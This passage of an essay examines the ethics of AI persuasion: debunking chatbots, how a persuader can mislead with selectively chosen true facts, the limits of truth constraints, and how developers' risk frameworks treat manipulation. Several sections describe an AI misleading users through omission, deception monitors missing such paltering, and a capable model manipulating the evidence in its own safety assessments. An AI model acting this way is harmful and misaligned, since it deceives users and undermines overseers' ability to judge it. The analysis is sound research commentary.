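In Galley's story, David is on his way to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation, so he has the relevant evidence ready, but he decides that Rebecca is a lost cause and doesn't argue with her. Galley thinks this silence is paternalistic because David distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons, so he doesn't try to persuade her, and he assumes that he is the better judge of her competence. In the philosopher P. F. Strawson's terms, he takes an "objective attitude" to her, treating her as something to be managed instead of someone to reason with. Galley thinks David should attribute her belief to an error, such as relying on poor sources, rather than to an inability to think about vaccines.

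The debunking experiments make David's silence harder to excuse. Before them, he could have cited a good deal of psychology to argue that evidence wouldn't change her mind. Now he has reason to think it might. Still, Galley's obligation is limited. David may keep quiet because he is tired or would rather drink his coffee, as long as his reason isn't contempt for her ability to think.

So trying to persuade someone can show more respect than staying politely silent. But respect, as Galley means it, also requires David to be willing to learn from Rebecca. If she mentions that a faulty batch of polio vaccine paralysed children in 1955, he should agree, and then explain what has changed since. A debunking model could concede that much, but its instructions don't allow it to concede the whole argument, even to someone like the woman who was right about the NSA.

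David might also send Rebecca a link to a debunking chatbot. It could probably tell her more about vaccines than he could, and it wouldn't get impatient. This is much like recommending a book if he would be glad to talk about it with her afterwards. But if he sends the link to avoid listening to her, he is still treating her as a lost cause, even if the chatbot changes her mind.

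## Would the verdict hold for a far more capable persuader?

If David sends Rebecca a link to a debunking chatbot today, she may become somewhat less sure that the government falsified the science on vaccines, or she may quit after two messages. In a few years, the same link could lead to a model with more knowledge of vaccines than any doctor and the ability to predict which true sentence would change her mind. The argument that today's dialogues are legitimate may not apply to that model, even if all its statements are true.

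### What the favourable verdict rests on

When the model sticks to accurate claims, the case for today's dialogues rests mainly on four points: people can check the claims afterwards, most people still lean towards their theory when the conversation ends, evidence accounts for most of the persuasion, and other sources can contradict the model.

Readers should still be able to check separate, specific claims from a far more capable model. They can look up whether a rod held out the flag on the Moon, however clever the model that mentions it. But a list of confirmed claims can still mislead through what it omits, and readers will only notice if they know what the model left out. This gets harder the more the model knows.

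The result about the midpoint is the least likely to hold for a more capable persuader, because it only describes how strong the effect was. If a stronger model lowered nearly everyone's belief from 80 points to 5, we could no longer treat the modest size of the change as a sign that people were weighing its arguments. The model might just have better arguments, but we would need other evidence to know that.

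A far more capable persuader might also rely less on facts. GPT-4 did much worse without them, but a model that could write like a great novelist, or keep up a friendship for a year, might have more effective tools than evidence.

Competition from other sources depends less on how capable the model is than on how people use it. Participants in the 2024 study talked to an AI for eight minutes and then spent two months among friends, newspapers and search results. If one company's model also summarises a person's news and answers their searches, some of those other sources are the same model. It is reassuring that a persuasive assistant hardly changed anyone's opinions in the eight-week experiment, but the main reason was that the subject seldom came up.

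### Is persuasive power still rising?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. "Superhuman" could mean somewhat more persuasive than the best humans, and models are already a few points more persuasive than elite debaters in written conversation. It could also mean able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and none of the experiments has found a persuader like that.

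There is fairly good evidence that models have become more persuasive. Chen and colleagues compared four models from mid-2025 with ordinary campaign videos. A conversation with a model raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. That study used an older model, Claude 3.5, in a similar setting and found no significant difference between the AI and the human.

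A model that writes 600 words has more opportunity to persuade than a one-minute video, so comparing their absolute effects favors the AI. The change since the earlier study is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues attribute it to general advances in capability, but their ranking makes this a little doubtful. The Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 was the least, although Grok 4's developer reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a very hard general exam.

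*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. It included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its result is compatible with older models having matched people and newer ones having started to surpass them. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories also suggest that newer models are more persuasive, because three of them lowered belief more than GPT-4o had when arguing against a theory, though in a separate sample.

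Any trend of this kind is hard to measure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) notes that persuasiveness scores aren't comparable between systems that differ in how interactive they are, so the score for a single message in one study can't serve as a baseline for a long conversation in another.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute expects future gains in persuasiveness to come from larger models, but perhaps more from better training after the initial stage. At the rate found in the *Levers* experiments, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about 5 points. That is not much more than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size. *Successive Training Stages* also concludes that later training is important, but it relies on the same experiments.

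Persuasive power still seems to be rising by a few points at a time, and nothing in these studies shows it levelling off. How fast it rises may depend on whether a company trains models to persuade. The newest models in the experiments are already several releases old, which is a reason to be cautious about any forecast.

### Twenty true facts

A persuader may cast doubt on the favourable verdict just by knowing more than the listener, even if the listener can resist it. Suppose there are twenty relevant facts about a claim, all true and independent of one another. Ten double the odds that the claim is true, and the other ten halve them. A listener who starts at 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) and hears all twenty will finish at 50 percent, because the changes cancel out.

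Suppose a speaker who wants her to believe the claim tells her five of the favourable facts and stops. Her odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 percent. The speaker has said nothing false, and her arithmetic is correct if she took the five facts for a fair sample.

Her mistake is to treat the facts as though she had come across them by chance. If she knows the speaker is selecting them, she should ask how easily he could have found five favourable facts if the claim were false. Suppose each fact has a two-thirds chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false, so that a favourable fact found by chance doubles the odds. A speaker with twenty facts to choose from will almost always find five favourable ones if the claim is true, but he will also find them about 85 percent of the time if it is false. Hearing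 them should therefore move her only from even odds to about 100 to 85, or 54 percent.

The right discount changes with the number of facts the speaker had to choose from:

| Facts the speaker could choose from | How confident five favourable facts should make her |
|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 50% |

She hears the same five sentences in every row, but the speaker knows a different amount in each, and she can't see how much. The more he knows, the weaker his selected facts are as evidence. She could protect herself by assuming the worst and ignoring everything he says, but then she would stay at 50 percent even when he had told her all he knew and she should be at 97 percent.

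The example assumes that the evidence is balanced, which isn't true for the moon landings. When the evidence is lopsided, a persuader who presents only facts that support the true side may leave the listener slightly too sure, but won't lead her to the wrong conclusion. Selecting facts this way is more dangerous for theories that remain open, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, and for most of politics.

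The problem gets worse if the speaker can predict how a particular listener will weigh each fact. Suppose she once worked in an archive and can't imagine anyone erasing an important tape except on purpose. She might think NASA's erasure of Apollo 11 recordings multiplies the odds of a hoax by eight, when it should hardly change them. Two facts that she overrates this much would raise her belief in a hoax from 50 percent to over 98 percent. She could allow perfectly for the number of facts the speaker had to choose from and still go wrong, because the speaker is choosing facts that she overrates.

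Today's models don't seem to do much of this. Giving them personal information added less than half a point in the *Levers* experiments. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) also suggests they can persuade without planning around what a listener believes and wants, which is roughly what "theory of mind" means here.

Researchers can already partly predict who will be easy to persuade, though they are still far from knowing which sentence will persuade a given person. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a machine-learning method to identify the participants in their four experiments who were easiest to persuade. They estimated the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 in the quarter who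 were easiest. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, frequent users of AI were more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference.

### Does a truth constraint get stronger or weaker?

A hopeful answer begins with the ordinary idea of legitimate persuasion, which we can apply even when one party knows far more than the other, as we already do with doctors and patients. A doctor may rely on knowledge her patient lacks, but she may not hide a treatment's side effects. The same rule still applies to a model that knows a thousand times more than she does.

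The experiments also give some reason for hope. People do respond to evidence, and the truth constraint weakened GPT-4o's promoting dialogues much more than its debunking ones. The constraint cut the share of clearly false claims in the promoting dialogues from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent. GPT-4o could evidently tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction, and a more knowledgeable model should be better at this.

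The same experiment supports a more worrying answer. When the constrained model did argue for a theory, it kept most of its usual effect while making few clearly false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues distinguish local truth, which concerns each claim, from global truth, which concerns the conclusion the claims jointly support. Their constraint mainly secured local truth. A speaker who can choose five favourable facts from twenty has no need to lie, and a model that knows more true facts loses less persuasive power by avoiding false ones.

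Greater knowledge therefore makes a truth constraint easier to obey and also easier to get around. Which effect is larger probably depends on what makes the model truthful. A model that must win an argument using only true statements has a strong incentive to mislead with them. But much of the benefit in the experiment came from conversations in which GPT-4o was told to promote a theory and often argued against it instead. A model strongly disposed to do that would become harder to misuse as it learned more.

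### When persuasion almost never fails

It isn't wrong in itself for a persuader to succeed nearly every time, though some people worry about a very capable persuader for that reason alone. Nearly everyone who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number accepts it, and nobody thinks Euclid manipulated them. But if the proof had contained a mistake, a careful reader could have found it. A very high success rate is a bad sign if the persuader would succeed about as often when arguing for a false conclusion.

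Even an honest persuader could convince too many people, because those who resist persuasion can help correct its mistakes. The imaginary chatbot of April 2013 might have left the woman who suspected the NSA confident enough in her suspicion to keep asking questions. A more persuasive chatbot with the same mistaken view could have convinced her and nearly everyone like her. The mistake would then have lasted longer, because hardly anyone would have been left to challenge it.

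Near-certain success also changes what people consent to. Agreeing to hear an argument is normally very different from agreeing to be persuaded by it. But if people know that practically everyone who starts the conversation ends up convinced, agreeing to start is very nearly agreeing to the result. They could then reasonably refuse to listen, though it would be close-minded to refuse to hear a friend's ordinary argument.

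A very high success rate on questions of value should make us suspicious. If a model always brought people who disagree about how to weigh jobs against pay to the same view of the minimum wage, it would probably be doing something besides informing them.

### Conditions for a stronger persuader

The natural first requirement is that the overall impression be accurate, as well as each claim. In the example, the listener could hear two favourable facts and two unfavourable ones and stay at 50 percent, just as she would after hearing all twenty, so a fair picture needn't take longer than a misleading one. Testers could check for fairness by showing people the facts the model left out and asking for a new rating. If the selection was fair, the rating should stay roughly the same. If the listener had heard only the five favourable facts, her rating should fall from 97 percent to 50. But the testers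 need to know the omitted facts. If the model knows a thousand facts and they know a hundred, they may pass a badly skewed selection.

A persuader should also be ready to give up its conclusion when shown evidence as strong as the evidence it expects to change the listener's mind. But a listener will rarely have evidence that a far more knowledgeable model lacks, so she will rarely see whether it can change its mind. Researchers would have to test this for her, for instance by asking the model to argue against a theory that is true and seeing whether it complies.

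These two conditions are standards for the persuader. Openness, opposition and outside checks matter mostly as ways of telling whether it meets them.

A listener who knows the speaker's instruction knows that the facts may be selected and can start to discount them, but she doesn't know how many facts the speaker had to choose from. She also may not discount them enough. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the AI's goal made no detectable difference to its effect, which was good news for consent. But on a balanced question, a listener who learns that the speaker picked his five facts from twenty should lower her confidence from 97 percent to 54, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people make corrections that large.

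A second model that argues the other side would help more in that case. If it chose five unfavourable facts, the listener would be back at 50 percent without having to estimate what anyone had left out. But a debate of fixed length can also mislead. Suppose that fourteen of the twenty facts favour the claim and six count against it. All twenty together put the odds at 256 to 1 in favour, a probability of more than 99 percent, yet five facts from each side would still leave the listener at 50 percent. The debate would have to continue until one side ran out. After six facts each, the second model would have none left and the first would have eight.

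The corrective conversations in the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues are the nearest existing test, but the correcting model had the easier task because it spoke last. Correcting a much stronger persuader might require an equally strong model, and two models from the same company could share the same blind spots.

Independent checking works well against forged documents and invented figures, but less well against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues warn that AI systems that monitor other models for deception may have the same trouble with it as human fact-checkers. A checker who looks for omissions would do better. But a human checker who has to discuss those omissions with a far more persuasive model could be persuaded too, so it would be safer if the checker didn't talk to the model.

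### What developers' risk frameworks cover

The large AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Google DeepMind added a category for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls this level exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage.

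Google recommends only moderately strict security for such a model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This is much the same as hoping that other sources will compete with the persuader. That hope is reasonable for present models, but a more capable persuader in wide enough use might undermine it.

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. The beta version tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited the tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI left persuasion to its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had by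 then reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises this decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI is thinking of "mundane and reversible" harms, and he doesn't expect the threat to stay that way. The experiments support OpenAI's view of present harms, since a correction within minutes reversed the effect of dialogues that promoted conspiracy beliefs. They can't show that corrections would still work against a much stronger persuader, or that people would still look for them.

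Regulation has since required companies to consider harmful manipulation again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains that it is one of four risks companies must always consider under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that code and a Californian law, so the framework includes manipulation. OpenAI sets out tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a campaign with thousands of fake accounts, but it seems less suited to a chatbot that gives each user a slightly skewed selection of true facts, because no single conversation would look like an attack.

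Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuading the public. Its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic treats manipulation as a possible fault in the model itself, and recommends that developers look for evidence that their models aren't disposed to deceive or manipulate users. It adds that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind safety assessments, in which case assessors should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A very capable persuader could then influence the people deciding whether it was safe.

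Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives priority to threats that combine great potential damage with high likelihood, and also considers how hard it would be to get early warning. The last criterion probably lowers the priority of persuasion, because campaigns to sway the public tend to build slowly and in view. Anthropic treats influence operations as misuse to detect and disrupt, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists them among seven areas of harm. This approach is defensible, though slightly awkward for Anthropic because Chen and colleagues found its models the most persuasive.

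These frameworks mostly concern people who use a model to do severe harm. A popular debunking chatbot that made only accurate claims, meant well and nearly always persuaded people would probably not reach any of their thresholds, even if it left its users much too certain. Google DeepMind's (2026) method might detect part of the problem, because it measures a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its success. Researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The model without explicit instructions is more relevant to a well-meant debunker, whose makers would never have told it to manipulate anyone.
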